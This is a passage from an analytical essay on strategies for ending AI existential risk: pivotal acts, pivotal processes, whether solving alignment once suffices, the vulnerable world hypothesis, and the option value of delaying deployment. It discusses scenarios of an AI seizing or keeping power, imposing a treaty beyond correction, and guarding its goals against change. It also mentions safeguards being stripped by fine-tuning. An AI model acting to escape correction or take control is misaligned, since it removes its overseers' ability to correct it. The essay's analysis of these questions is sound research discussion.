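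The argument gives the agent a motive to protect its goals but doesn't guarantee that it will succeed. An AI that designs a more capable successor has to get its own goals into that successor, which is the same problem its human designers faced. The argument also assumes that the agent's goals are fairly coherent. People revise theirs all the time, often gladly, and an AI whose behaviour varies from one context to the next may have no single goal to protect. In a world of many competing agents, the prevailing goals could change even if no agent changed its mind, because agents that cared only about growth might crowd out the rest. The argument is most convincing for a single dominant agent that already understands its own workings.

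Arbital's wording allows an agent to be stable without having fixed goals, as long as its "meta-preference framework", meaning its way of deciding what to want, stays the same. A civilisation could keep its methods of moral argument for a million years while its conclusions continued to improve, which is much more attractive than fixing its goals permanently.

### The value achievement dilemma

If a surviving civilisation ends up with superintelligence, the practical problem is to reach a good version of that outcome. Arbital calls this the value achievement dilemma, the question of how life from Earth can achieve an acceptable share of its potential value. Aligning AI is one part of the answer, but there may be other routes, such as greatly enhancing human intelligence so that people might solve the problems that defeat researchers today.

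Arbital sets a double test for any proposed alternative to aligned AI:

- It must be easier or safer than the easiest form of the alignment problem whose solution would transform the situation.
- If it succeeds, it must open a clear path to victory.

The second requirement rules out many proposals that sound sensible. One is an oracle, an AI that only answers questions. Its designers lock it inside three layers of simulation and let it output only formal proofs of theorems they chose in advance. A separate program checks each proof and outputs 1 if it is valid and 0 if it isn't, and nobody ever reads the proof itself. The AI can send the outside world only a single bit, at a fixed time, so it has almost no way to manipulate anyone.

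Such an oracle may well be safer than an AI that acts freely in the world. But nobody has a plan for saving the world by learning that certain theorems have proofs, and other laboratories would go on building unrestricted systems.

An advocate of the oracle could reply that better mathematics would help alignment researchers. Arbital's *Pivotal act* answers that the oracle would be only one of many contributions to mathematics, which is only one of many contributions to alignment. It adds that Yudkowsky's Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) would make the oracle a high priority if someone thought of a spectacularly clever use for it.

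"A clear path to victory" is a demanding standard, and nobody can yet show that alignment work meets it. Arbital says only that such work is *intended* to leave a clear path, and supporters of an international treaty could say the same about the treaty. The fairest way to apply the standard is to ask of every strategy, including alignment, what would happen next if it worked.

### Pivotal acts and the deck of cards

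Yudkowsky calls something that meets the second requirement a pivotal act. Arbital defines it as an action that makes "a large positive difference a billion years later". It also describes a newer use of the term, for good events that either secure a win or make one drastically more likely.

Arbital explains the idea with a deck of cards that contains a few aces and many other cards. The aces are superintelligences, red for good ones and black for disastrous ones. The dealing continues until an ace appears or some other card stops it. A voice assistant is one of the cards that don't stop the dealing, so the dealing continues even if the companies that sell voice assistants have no interest in superintelligence.

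| Card | Effect | Classification |
|---|---|---|
| Black ace | Ends the deal in disaster | Existential catastrophe |
| Red ace | Ends the deal well | A win |
| Joker that keeps all aces from appearing | Ends the danger and the hope together | Hugely significant, but not necessarily good |
| Card that raises the red share of aces from 10% to 90% | Transforms the odds | Pivotal |
| Card that raises the chance of a red ace from 50% to 51% | Improves the odds a little | Highly desirable, not pivotal |
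| Card that makes the dealing 1% slower | Changes only the timing | Not significant |

Arbital's example of an act that greatly improves the odds is using an AI with limited abilities to copy fifty human researchers into computers and run them at 10,000 times normal speed. Each day would give them about 27 years to work on alignment and check their results. They might still fail, so this act wouldn't save the world by itself. It would be pivotal because the researchers would no longer have to work at the same speed as their competitors.

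If robotic cars all malfunctioned at once and ran over pedestrians, humanity would carry on, so Arbital doesn't count that as an existential catastrophe. By the same standard, it doesn't count curing cancer as a pivotal act. A world government that closely monitored dangerous technologies is a borderline case.

The boundary between a one-point improvement and a pivotal act is hard to defend on arithmetic alone. Forty cards that each added one point would raise the chance of a red ace from 50% to 90%, and anyone who thinks the stakes are astronomical should want every one of those points. Arbital defends the boundary on practical grounds, using the example of a funder who offers grants for AI safety and an applicant who would rather write an easy paper on unemployed lorry drivers. The applicant argues that unemployment slows growth, which makes countries hostile, which makes an AI arms race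 harder to prevent. Almost any project could be justified by a chain like that. Arbital concedes that such a strict definition would be unnecessary if people could reliably measure each project's effect.

### A card that has now come up

Arbital lists proving the Riemann hypothesis among events that settle nothing. Bernhard Riemann proposed the hypothesis, which concerns the distribution of the prime numbers, in 1859. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof that he had found "working with Claude", according to a statement quoted in *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths* (Yates, 2026). The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. A day later the Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

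The episode came surprisingly close to the theorem-proving oracle, giving mathematicians something very like its output of 1. Breitner (2026), in *Riemann con leche*, calls the proof AI-written, and nobody had to read it to know that it worked. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, notes that Alpöge released no human-readable paper and that the checks don't explain the proof. The Lean and Mathlib communities ran several checkers on an inert copy of the proof, so that any malicious code in the original couldn't affect them. Two of those checkers had been formally proved never to accept a false proof.

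The classification held, because knowing that the hypothesis is true did not align any AI system or stop any laboratory from building the next one. The definition is meant to exclude hopeful chains of events, such as one in which verified proof checkers could lead to secure software that helps people contain AI.

Romero (2026), in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*, takes the opposite view of the proof's importance, and he may be right about mathematics. The proof is also strong evidence of what AI can now do, which matters a great deal to anyone planning for superintelligence. In the card game, the proof was an ordinary card that gave the players reason to think an ace was near the top of the deck.

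### Safe, but useless

Safety alone doesn't make an AI pivotal either. Arbital gives the examples of Google Maps and a rock with "2 + 2 = 4" painted on it, which are perfectly safe but not pivotal. Nate Soares, Yudkowsky's colleague at MIRI, dislikes the phrase "AI safety" partly because he thinks it encourages researchers to build something harmless and declare success. He thinks the hard task is to build an AI that can end the acute risk period without killing everyone. The acute risk period is the time during which some actor could cause an existential catastrophe by building unsafe advanced AI. Ending it would give humanity time to work out how to make the long-run future go well.

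Soares sets a very low bar by calling such a powerful AI safe if deploying it has at most a 50% chance of killing more than a billion people. He doesn't mean that people should be content with those odds, but he thinks that anyone who met this bar with an AI powerful enough to end the acute risk period would have solved most of the alignment problem and could then reduce the danger much further.

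He compares this to a randomised computation that gives the right answer 51% of the time. A programmer can run it thousands of times, take the majority answer and be almost certain it is right. The comparison is weaker for AI, because repetition helps only if the errors are independent and the designers survive them. If the designers have all misunderstood the same thing, a second attempt will probably go wrong in the same way.

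In *But what about the benefits of smarter-than-human AI?*, Yudkowsky says that he and Soares would both consider it "a great tragedy" if superintelligence were never built, though he also argues that rushing would destroy the benefits. They would not count a world without superintelligence as a lasting solution, even if it is far better than a catastrophe.

### How much time would it buy?

In the most discussed kind of pivotal act, an aligned AI prevents everyone else from building a dangerous one. This would remove the pressure of competition, but the people in charge of the AI might still not have much time. They could quarrel over who controlled it, or fear that they would soon lose control. They would then have to decide quickly what a permanent, more powerful successor should value.

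Suppose one proposal for the successor looks excellent but combines people's preferences in a subtly flawed way, and adopting it would lead humanity to die out contentedly over a few dozen generations. Someone would probably notice the flaw if people had a century to study the proposal, but perhaps nobody would if they had only a month.

Stopping rival projects is therefore only part of a solution. A six-year halt would be enough if a second project was certain to succeed in that time. Without such a project, the halt has to last as long as the remaining work takes, and nobody knows how long that is. It may be impossible to tell at the time whether an act is pivotal, because that depends on what people do with the opportunity it creates.

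### One actor or many?

The AI researcher Andrew Critch objects to any laboratory planning such an act. His *"Pivotal Act" Intentions* (2022) examines an argument he had heard from dozens of people. Advanced AI could cause human extinction, the argument goes, and even if the first group to build it does so safely, some other group probably won't. The first group should therefore use its AI to shut down the others by force. Critch accepts both premises, but adds that the world, not the first group, would be allowing the others to continue. He rejects the conclusion because the first group doesn't have to act alone. Long before its AI is that powerful, the group could demonstrate the AI's surprising abilities to influential outsiders, who could then help regulate the technology.

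Critch also thinks that merely intending to carry out a pivotal act does harm. Other laboratories would fear for their property and physical safety, so they would race harder and take more risks. The laboratory planning the act would have to recruit people comfortable with an "us against the world" attitude, who might come to distrust one another. If the laboratory acquired a powerful AI, its staff would feel pressure to use it before anyone could stop them. Critch wants humanity to be able to shut down runaway AI, but he doesn't want AI companies to be the ones preparing to do it.

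One commenter on that post replied that "'Humanity should do X' is not a plan". The commenter thought that people who favour pivotal acts are more pessimistic about persuading global institutions, rather than making a logical mistake. Another commenter questioned a premise that Critch had accepted, suggesting that a safe and leading AI project might protect people through better defences, deterrence and help with negotiations, even while other projects continued.

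*Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* (Critch, 2022) offers an alternative. It defines a pivotal outcome as a change big enough to put humanity on a safe path, whoever brings it about. One example is an "AI immune system", in which the internet becomes far more secure and a distributed network can shut down computers that appear to be running rogue AI. This would be a pivotal act if one institution imposed it on the world, and a pivotal process if many states and companies each built part of it. Critch argues that a process is safer because it changes the world piece by piece, and easier because it causes less alarm, though he doesn't predict that it will succeed.

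Yudkowsky replied that the proposal sounded less frightening than a pivotal act only because it was vaguer. He asked who would monitor every computer in the world and what would happen to countries that refused. These are fair questions, since a network that could switch off any computer would be dangerous whoever controlled it. But they apply at least as much to a single laboratory that imposed such a network.

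Rob Bensinger, also of MIRI, replied in the same discussion that he would welcome a process if it turned out to be the most likely way to succeed, but he didn't want to rule out acts in advance when there might be very few workable options. He suspected that something fairly local and discrete would be necessary. He worried that in plans with many actors and stages, it would be harder to tell which step was supposed to save the world, and so harder to spot flaws. He also worried that committees would delay promising projects until it was too late.

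Bensinger also distinguished actions that are unlikely to *cause* a bad outcome from actions that are unlikely to be *followed* by one. When American regulators restricted Covid-19 tests early in the pandemic, they reduced the harm that faulty tests could do, but the shortage of tests did much more harm. A laboratory that renounces pivotal acts may likewise become less dangerous itself while leaving the world in more danger. He favoured slowing the whole field down, but opposed slowing the most careful project when it was finally building advanced AI, because he expected less careful projects to be close behind.

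A commenter who disagreed with Bensinger attributed the dispute to different expectations about how the world changes. Some people expect many small influences to change it gradually, while others expect a few sharp turns. Those who expect sharp turns will look for one decisive act and will tend to overlook, for example, a programme that persuades a fifth of AI developers each year to take safety seriously. Nuclear power stations support the gradual view, since most of their safety comes from many overlapping precautions. Bensinger's side can answer that advanced AI might be an exception, and that we couldn't tell this in advance from a rule based on power stations.

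The events of 2026 partly tested Critch's hope that demonstrations would persuade outsiders. The break-in at Hugging Face was about as vivid as a demonstration could be without a disaster, yet it didn't persuade the American president to slow down. That is discouraging for a pivotal process, but it gives little reason to trust one company to act alone, since the companies themselves soon resumed the training they had paused.

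## Would solving AI alignment once make the world safe for good?

Most plans for ending the acute risk period, whether through one actor or many, rely on aligned AI. Even if someone builds it, alignment may not be the last great problem humanity has to solve without AI's help.

There is a good argument that solving alignment once would make the world permanently safe. Suppose a superintelligence wants what is best for humanity and is far ahead of every other system. It has a reason to stop anyone from building an unaligned rival, which could ruin everything. It may also have the means, since it could find hidden data centres, secure the world's computers and devise a treaty that rival governments would sign. It could then work on other dangers, for instance by preparing defences against engineered plagues before anyone creates them. Unlike human rulers, who die and may have worse heirs, it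 could stay in power indefinitely. If it protects its goals, as advanced agents plausibly would, it will still be doing all this in a thousand years.

In *Avoiding perpetual risk from TAI* (2022), AI safety researcher Stephen Casper takes seriously the hope that solving alignment once would make the world safe for good, but argues that this would require a great deal. Casper traces the hope back at least to Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, which discusses the possibility that a flourishing future might be as hard to leave as extinction. If so, solving alignment would take the world straight to security in the four-state model.

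However, the hopeful argument uses "aligned" in a demanding sense, to mean an AI that cares about humanity's long-run future and so would try to prevent later disasters. Much of today's alignment research has the more modest aim of building AI that does what its operators intend, and such an AI will prevent those disasters only if its operators ask.

### What else has to go right

Casper asks what would have to be true of whoever controls transformative AI, meaning AI powerful enough to do catastrophic harm. Casper calls these controllers "the regime", which could be made up of people, AI systems or both.

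The regime has to be exclusive, meaning closed to anyone who would cause havoc with the technology. Otherwise one terrorist group or reckless company could cause a disaster, however well everyone else behaved. Casper doubts that the leaders could keep others out, because AI developers tend to make the same breakthroughs at about the same time. Between April and November 2022, OpenAI, Google, Midjourney and Meta unveiled systems that generate images or video from written descriptions. A leading company can't legally spy on its competitors, antitrust law may stop it from crushing them, and some will be in other countries. If several parties share control, each will prefer to leave the burden of policing to another.

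The current proposals for excluding people from AI development are drastic. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of its AI governance work describes an international "off switch" that could lead to a halt, an American project that races to build superintelligence and control AI development worldwide, and a world in which countries sabotage or threaten one another's projects. It also describes light-touch regulation, which would exclude hardly anyone because it would leave companies mostly free.

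The regime also has to be benevolent. An AI that obeys its controllers perfectly may still produce a terrible future if they are selfish or short-sighted. Casper points to the fossil fuel industry as evidence that companies will pursue profitable activities that endanger the planet, and to billionaires as evidence that great wealth doesn't reliably make people altruistic. Competition could make this worse if safe AI costs more to build, because developers who pay for safety might fall behind.

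Stability is the requirement that bears most directly on lasting safety. A good regime could fall to a coup or slowly become corrupt, and control over much of the world would be a powerful incentive for both. Casper's example of a long-lived government is the Venetian Republic, which lasted about 1,100 years and changed a great deal in that time. A regime with a constant yearly chance of failing and an average lifespan of 1,100 years would have about a 9% chance of failing in any given century and about a 1 in 9,000 chance of lasting ten thousand years. Venice had no superintelligence to help it, but a permanent solution would have to last far longer than any human precedent.

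Casper makes the usual distinction between outer alignment, which means giving the AI the right objective, and inner alignment, which means making sure the trained system pursues it. Off-switches and corrigibility (a disposition to accept correction) might limit the damage from mistakes.

Resilience, the ability to survive disasters and recover from them, would help when something goes wrong. Casper thinks there might be a fair amount of time between the creation of a dangerous AI and human extinction, because gaining influence over the world would be hard for an AI for some of the same reasons it is hard for people and countries. Governments could use that time to shut down a firm or disconnect parts of the internet. They would have much less time if the AI were far more capable than its opponents.

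If exclusivity, benevolence, stability and alignment each had an independent 80% chance of holding, the chance of all four holding would be only about 41%. But they are not independent, because an aligned superintelligence could make its controllers much better at keeping rivals out and detecting plots. This effect is part of the hopeful argument.

A commenter on Casper's post suggested that alignment might even supply the benevolence. The commenter argued that laws and contracts restrain people because nobody is vastly more capable than everyone else. A much more capable party could ignore them, as humans can when dealing with animals, so its behavior would depend on its own goals. Learning how to give such a party good goals would also solve easier problems, such as making states serve their citizens. Casper accepted that better methods could help benevolent developers compete, but replied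 that a terrorist with a well-aligned AI would be very bad news. Casper's reply treats an AI as aligned if it does what its operator wants, while the commenter's conclusion depends on a more demanding sense, in which the AI's own goals are good.

### "Delaying the inevitable"

The AI researcher Paul Christiano had raised a more general doubt six years earlier. *Handling destructive technology* (Christiano, 2016) describes solving "AI control", a term that then covered much of what people now call alignment, as "delaying the inevitable". According to this argument, someone will eventually invent a technology so destructive that humanity can survive only by coordinating to prevent its use. If people learn to coordinate that well before dangerous AI arrives, they can prevent anyone from building it, even without knowing how to align it. If they never learn, a later technology will destroy them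 even if they solve alignment.

Christiano nevertheless thought that solving alignment would be very valuable, because it would give people more time to get organised. He illustrated this with a crude calculation in a discussion of the essay. Suppose there is a 20% chance that the world learns to coordinate before dangerous AI arrives. If AI were the last danger, solving alignment would raise the chance of survival from 20% to 100%. Now suppose another danger follows, and a world that has not yet learned to coordinate has a 50% chance of learning before it arrives. Solving alignment then raises the chance of survival from 20% to 60%. The later danger halves the benefit from 80 percentage points to 40, which is still an enormous gain.

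The result depends on the assumed 50% chance. Christiano thought the real figure was at least that high, partly because AI could help people coordinate. The other person in the discussion found this very optimistic, since the essay had argued only that AI might help coordination as much as destruction. If the figure were 10%, solving alignment would raise the chance of survival by eight points. In terms of the four-state model, Christiano treated an aligned world as a holding state from which security is easier to reach.

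In an interview with AXRP (2021), a podcast about AI risk, Christiano guessed that the possibility of failing to align AI makes the future 10% or 20% worse in expectation. The estimate includes the chance of success, and a complete failure would destroy nearly all of the future's value. Christiano called this one of the worst problems humanity faces but not the majority of what might go wrong, and added that humanity cannot take many 20% losses. Five such losses would leave about a third of the original value, and ten would leave about a ninth.

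When Casper published his requirements, Christiano questioned whether they described an AI governance problem. He argued that if technology keeps making irreversible destruction easier, people need institutions that can cope with any such technology. The solution might not involve AI, and access to advanced AI might not be the main source of political power, so he wasn't convinced that a community focused on AI was the right one to work on it. He also doubted that aligned AI automatically creates a catastrophic risk. He thought solving alignment would give people an unknown amount of time before something else went wrong, and the longer that took, the more politics might have changed.

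Casper declined to say whether the problem was mostly about AI or mostly general, but replied that many of the useful measures are specific to AI. Regulators can, for example, audit AI models and control the supply of advanced chips, and Casper thought too few people were working on such measures. The two positions are compatible, since audits and chip controls could prevent an AI disaster this decade but would do little about a biological weapon that needed no chips.

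### The vulnerable world hypothesis

Christiano's argument assumes that some later technology exists that an uncoordinated world could not survive. Bostrom examines that assumption in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) by comparing invention to drawing balls from an urn. So far people have drawn mostly white balls, which are beneficial inventions, and some grey ones, which do moderate harm or have both good and bad effects. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. People can't uninvent a technology once they have it, and Bostrom thinks they have avoided a black ball by luck rather than care.

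Nuclear weapons could have been a "black ball", Bostrom's term for a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. They require several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are difficult and expensive to make. Bostrom imagines that physicists in the 1930s had instead found a way to make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. Governments could not have kept the method secret forever or confiscated every pane of glass, and a catastrophe would have been likely even if only a few people in every million wanted to destroy a city.

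The hypothesis is that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world has sufficiently left what Bostrom calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". This is roughly the present world order, and it has three features:

- States cannot reliably stop individuals and small groups from doing things that almost everyone condemns.
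- There is no reliable way to solve global coordination problems, especially when national security is at stake.
- People and states have very varied motives. Many act largely out of self-interest, and a few would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves.

Bostrom defines devastation as something at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world output that lasts over a decade. This is much less severe than an existential catastrophe, so the hypothesis could be true even if humanity would eventually recover.

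A black ball could cause a catastrophe even if no fanatics used it. A new weapon might give an overwhelming advantage to whichever state struck first. Bostrom notes that a race to superintelligence could be dangerous in a similar way, because the leading developer might have to choose between launching an unsafe system and losing to someone more reckless. Or millions of ordinary people might profit from an activity that does slight damage each time but ruins the world in total, as a much worse form of global warming could. Catastrophe could also come by accident, for example if a physics experiment destroyed the planet even though everyone had coordinated and agreed that it was safe. Better policing wouldn't prevent such an accident, but a superintelligence that checked the calculations might.

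Bostrom considers several ways to make a vulnerable world safe. Ending all technological development would be unrealistic, and permanent stagnation would itself be an existential catastrophe. Changing people's motives would do little to protect against easily made weapons. Nobody knows whether destroying civilisation would take one fanatic or a hundred thousand, so halving the number of fanatics might cut the risk by only 5% or 10%.

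A general solution would therefore need extremely effective policing within states and strong governance between them. Bostrom illustrates the policing with a "High-tech Panopticon", in which everyone wears a tag with cameras and microphones, AI analyses the recordings, and officers intervene if something looks suspicious. It would cost about $140 per person per year, less than 1% of world output. Governments might have to build it before they knew they needed it, since they could have only days of warning before an attack. Bostrom acknowledges that such a system could help despots, and that a captured world government might never allow itself to be replaced.

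Bostrom thinks some inventions would make worldwide surveillance necessary, but his paper leaves open whether such inventions exist and gives no overall verdict on whether to build such a system. *enlightenment values in a vulnerable world*, a critical essay, overstates this position when it reads Bostrom as explicitly advocating worldwide surveillance. Bostrom would start with narrower measures, such as background checks for people who work in certain biology laboratories, but warns that the protection they give "might be temporary".

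An aligned superintelligence could supply much of what Bostrom thinks is missing, perhaps by less oppressive means than making everyone wear a camera, but only if it were used for that purpose. If companies sold aligned AI to billions of customers and every major government had its own, the semi-anarchic condition would persist, and people would invent new technologies, including potentially catastrophic ones, much faster.

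### Aligned systems and dangerous knowledge

Michael Nielsen worries about this situation. In *ASI existential risk* (2025), he imagines a member of a doomsday cult asking a superintelligence to design a virus as contagious as measles and as deadly as Ebola. Such people exist. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo ran chemical and biological weapons programmes in the 1990s, and some of its members were trying to bring about the apocalypse.

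An aligned system would refuse dangerous requests, but Nielsen doubts that every system would. Armies and many open-source developers will want AI that tells them everything. People can also remove a model's safeguards. Nielsen cites the biologist Kevin Esvelt, who found that a few hundred dollars of extra training made an openly available model far more helpful to someone trying to obtain pandemic agents. Nielsen thinks unrestricted systems will always be easier to build than aligned ones, because understanding reality is a clear goal, while deciding which truths an AI should withhold requires agreement among people who disagree.

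Nielsen concludes that safety is a property of a system in a particular environment, not of the system alone. Safer matches, for example, are not enough to protect a city from fire. By one estimate he cites, the United States spent $273 billion on fire protection in 2014 and still suffered $55 billion in losses. People have lived with fire for millennia and still have to pay for protection every year.

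Nielsen goes further and argues that much alignment research has probably increased the danger. Christiano helped lead the development of reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains models on people's judgements of their answers. This technique made ChatGPT polite enough to be a huge commercial success, which helped start an AI race. Nielsen would rather see people work on governance, on defences outside the AI companies, or on a slowdown. One can accept that alignment is insufficient without accepting that research on it has increased the danger. That depends on how fast AI would have advanced without the research and how badly the resulting systems would have behaved.

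Nielsen thinks the best sceptical reply is that society would respond as it usually does. Governments could control the equipment for making viruses, companies could screen orders for dangerous genetic sequences, and everyone would have superintelligence to help them. Nielsen agrees that this approach has worked for thousands of inventions and will keep working for a while. He also grants that someone in 5000 BCE who was told that individuals would one day have a thousand times more destructive power might have predicted ruin and failed to foresee the rule of law. But he worries that AI will produce new dangers faster than institutions can adapt, and that some weapons may have no adequate defence.

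The AI safety researcher Steve Byrnes raised a different objection, arguing that if a single superintelligence is going to dominate the world, its values will determine what happens, so alignment is the goal. Nielsen replied that alignment would still be a means to safety, and one that the market already supplies. This doesn't fully answer Byrnes, because companies have a commercial reason to make AI obedient and pleasant but much less reason to make it a good ruler. But Byrnes's argument requires a single dominant system, so much of the safety would come from that system having no rivals.

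### Losing influence without a takeover

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) argues that humanity could suffer an existential catastrophe even if no AI ever seizes power and nobody intends harm, as Nielsen's cultist does. People might gradually lose influence over the systems that run society as AI takes over their roles, even without a sudden leap in what AI can do.

Imagine that every AI does exactly what its operator wants. A company replaces its staff with AI because its competitors have done so. Other companies follow, and the government comes to rely on taxes from AI businesses instead of wages. The government now has less reason to keep its citizens educated and content, and AI can replace any officials or soldiers who object. Citizens may still vote, but they can no longer strike, and most of the information they vote on comes from AI.

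*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) maps an economic version of this process, in which AI pushes people out of paid work until they cannot afford basic necessities. Because this process has no single culprit or defining event, better training methods at one laboratory would not be enough to prevent it. Much of the prevention would have to come from managing how society adopts AI and making sure that people's needs are met.

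Defenders of the hopeful view can reply that good AI advisers would see this coming and warn people. Citizens could then tax AI businesses, share the proceeds and reserve important decisions for humans while they still had the power to insist. Kulveit and colleagues also think people can avoid the outcome, but only with international coordination, comprehensive regulation and much new research. Without coordination, warnings would be of limited use, because a company or country that acted on them alone would lose out.

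*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises these scenarios for assuming that technological progress will continue without interruption. This is a fair objection to treating the loss of influence as inevitable, since a war, a financial crash or a political revolt could interrupt the process and give people a chance to change course. It is a weaker argument that the loss couldn't happen, because an interruption might only postpone it, and people who already depended on AI for food and electricity might be keen to restart the machines.

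### Able and permitted

Hardly anyone in this debate thinks an aligned superintelligence would be useless against later dangers. People disagree about whether the first aligned systems could settle those problems, and whether anyone would let them.

Whether aligned AIs can solve later problems depends partly on timing. *Six Thoughts on AI Safety* criticises a popular plan in which developers first build an AI that excels at AI research, then have it solve alignment, and only then deploy more general systems. According to the essay, there will probably be no clear gap between these stages. Later problems could raise the same difficulty, because the AI that helps one group design a defence may arrive at about the same time as the AI that helps another group design the weapon. A system several years ahead of its rivals would be in a much better position than one three months ahead. But even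 a very large lead might not help if no defence against a weapon is possible, or if the solution requires the consent of people who refuse to give it.

Governments' permission could be harder to obtain. China would be unlikely to let an American company's AI inspect its laboratories, and the American government would be equally reluctant to accept a Chinese inspector. An AI that defers to its operators could propose an excellent treaty, but governments might reject it. An AI that imposed the treaty anyway might succeed, but people could no longer correct it and would have to hope that its designers had got its values right.

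Someone who expects one system to be far ahead, with good values and the authority to act, can reasonably believe that solving alignment once would be almost enough. But if many systems have similar abilities and answer to different owners, solving alignment would mainly give those owners more time, and they would still have to agree on how to use it.

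## What is a reversible safe state worth?

More time helps only if people can stay in the safe state until they are ready to leave, and can then leave it. Calling a safe state "reversible" can mean that people can choose to leave it with better outcomes still within reach, which is an advantage, or that it may lapse and return the world to danger against their will, which is a weakness.

Many proposals would create a safe state that is reversible but also unstable. For example, a company that stops training its most capable model can resume whenever it likes, so a rival's progress can push it into resuming too early.

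| Arrangement | Can people leave it on purpose? | Can it easily lapse? |
|---|---|---|
| One company's voluntary pause | Yes | Yes |
| A treaty with inspections and an agreed test for ending it | Yes | Less easily |
| A ban that no government dares to repeal and none enforces | No | Yes |
| A permanent dictatorship that forbids advanced AI | No | No |

The unenforced ban is especially bad because it stops developers who obey the law and lets the others continue. Measures that prevent a lapse often make a deliberate exit harder too, as dismantling the world's chip factories would. It also matters who can leave, because if one government can abandon a treaty whenever it likes, its deliberate exit is a lapse for everyone else.

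Reversibility is also a matter of degree. In *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm*, Sunstein (2008) complains that irreversibility is poorly defined, since time runs one way and any loss is in a sense irreversible. In *Adding important nuances to "preserve option value" arguments*, MichaelA (2023) suggests asking how much of an action's effect would remain if people came to regret it. Some effects fade once people stop sustaining them, as when a halt to training ends because the order expires. Others take work to undo, as when a company that has dismissed its researchers has to hire them again.

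### Option value

In the 1970s, economists worked out the value of keeping a choice open. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, showed that uncertainty about a project's environmental costs can be a reason to restrict it. Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, considered a ring road around Paris that would destroy public forest. If the government waited a year, it could still build the road, but once it built the road it couldn't get the old forest back. Henry proved that planners who replace uncertain benefits with their average values will make irreversible choices too often, even if they don't mind taking risks.

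The extra value of the choice that leaves later choices open is its option value. Suppose that acting is worth *A* and keeping things as they are is worth *K*, and that people are unsure of at least one of these. If they find out before they choose, they can take whichever is larger. If they choose now, they can only take whichever is larger on average. In the form given by Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, the difference is

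option value = E[max(*A*, *K*)] − max(E[*A*], E[*K*]),

where E means the average over all the possibilities. It is never negative, because people who know more can always make the choice they would have made anyway. Fisher showed that the same formula describes a firm's option to postpone building a factory. Postponing is valuable only if the firm learns something by waiting, and the information is valuable only if the firm is still free to change its plans.

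A government might have to decide whether to let a company switch on a powerful new AI. Switching it on now has an 80% chance of an outcome worth 100 and a 20% chance of an outcome worth nothing, for an average of 80. Keeping the world as it is would be worth 40. Waiting would reduce the value of whatever happens by 5, but the government would learn which outcome the AI would bring. It could then allow the AI if the outcome would be good, and get 100, or keep the world as it is if not, and get 40. The average is 88, or 83 after subtracting the 5 for waiting, so waiting is better by 3.

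The government needs a much higher chance of success to justify acting now if it can learn more by waiting. If it expected to learn nothing, it should switch on the AI whenever the chance of success was above 40%. If it can wait and find out, it should switch on the AI immediately only when that chance is above 87.5%. The OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter on cost-benefit analysis, gives the general rule that an irreversible project has to be better than waiting, which is a stricter test than being better than never doing it.

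People seem to follow this logic, at least in the laboratory. Rauchs and Willinger (1996), in *Experimental Evidence on the Irreversibility Effect*, found strong support for Henry's prediction that people who expect more information later will choose a more reversible position today. The prediction is most reliable for all-or-nothing choices. When the question is how much to build, expecting to learn more doesn't always favour building less.

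Option value can also be fairly small. The OECD describes a study of tropical forests in Costa Rica in which uncertainty justified some extra conservation, but how much the forests were worth mattered considerably more. The same may be true of AI. In the example, the option is worth only 8 points, while lowering the estimated chance of success from 80% to 60% would reduce the value of acting now by 20 points.

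### How a wait can fail

Waiting is better in the example only because people learn something, act on it, and stay safe until they have done so. Suppose they learn the truth only with probability *L*, and otherwise switch on the AI anyway. Waiting is then worth

88*L* + 80(1 − *L*) − 5 = 75 + 8*L*,

which is more than 80 only if *L* is above 0.625.

Now suppose they are certain to learn the truth if the wait holds, but it lapses with probability *d*. A rival might force the government to switch on the AI in a hurry, which is worth only 70. Waiting is then worth

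88(1 − *d*) + 70*d* − 5 = 83 − 18*d*,

which is more than 80 only if *d* is below 1/6.

Even if the wait lasts long enough for the truth to come out, the people in charge may ignore it. If they always act on good news but ignore bad news half the time, waiting is worth only 79. They make the right decision 90% of the time, but all their mistakes come when the news is bad, which is when waiting was supposed to help.

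| What happens during the wait | Value of waiting (acting now is worth 80) |
|---|---|
| People learn the truth, act on it and stay safe | 83 |
| There is a 50% chance of learning the truth | 79 |
| There is a 25% chance of a lapse | 78.5 |
| Leaders ignore bad news half the time | 79 |
| A 90% chance of learning, a 90% chance of heeding bad news and a 10% chance of a lapse | 79.8 |

In the last row, waiting is still slightly worse than acting now, even though everything is fairly likely to go right. But this example assumes the AI is quite likely to be safe. If its chance of success were 50%, and a rushed launch again lowered it by 10 points, the same imperfect wait would be worth about 59, compared with 50 for acting now. When the technology is more dangerous, waiting can be better than acting now even if more is likely to go wrong with the wait.

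*Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026), which models how companies adopt AI, cites a similar warning from the business researchers Adner and Levinthal that not every sequence of decisions contains a real option. A real option exists only if the holder has a credible right to choose later, limited losses in the meantime, and a meaningful decision still to make. If an AI company's investors would never let it stop, its promise to stop if tests go badly doesn't give it a real option.

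Waiting can also be worthwhile if we learn nothing new but the action itself improves. MichaelA gives this as the other good reason for delay. In the example, safety research would have to raise the chance of success from 80% to more than 85% to make up for what is lost by waiting.

### What can people learn by waiting?

The OECD chapter points out that people gain no information from delay if it can't reduce their ignorance. Charlier's *Effet irréversibilité et information endogène* shows that the argument for caution can disappear when only an irreversible commitment brings new information. Charlier's example is the release of genetically modified organisms.

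Superintelligence might be such a case, since tests on a weak system may not show how a much stronger one would behave. This is a weaker argument for going ahead than it would be with crops, because people can't learn from a mistake that kills them. But ten years of waiting might still leave the most important question unanswered.

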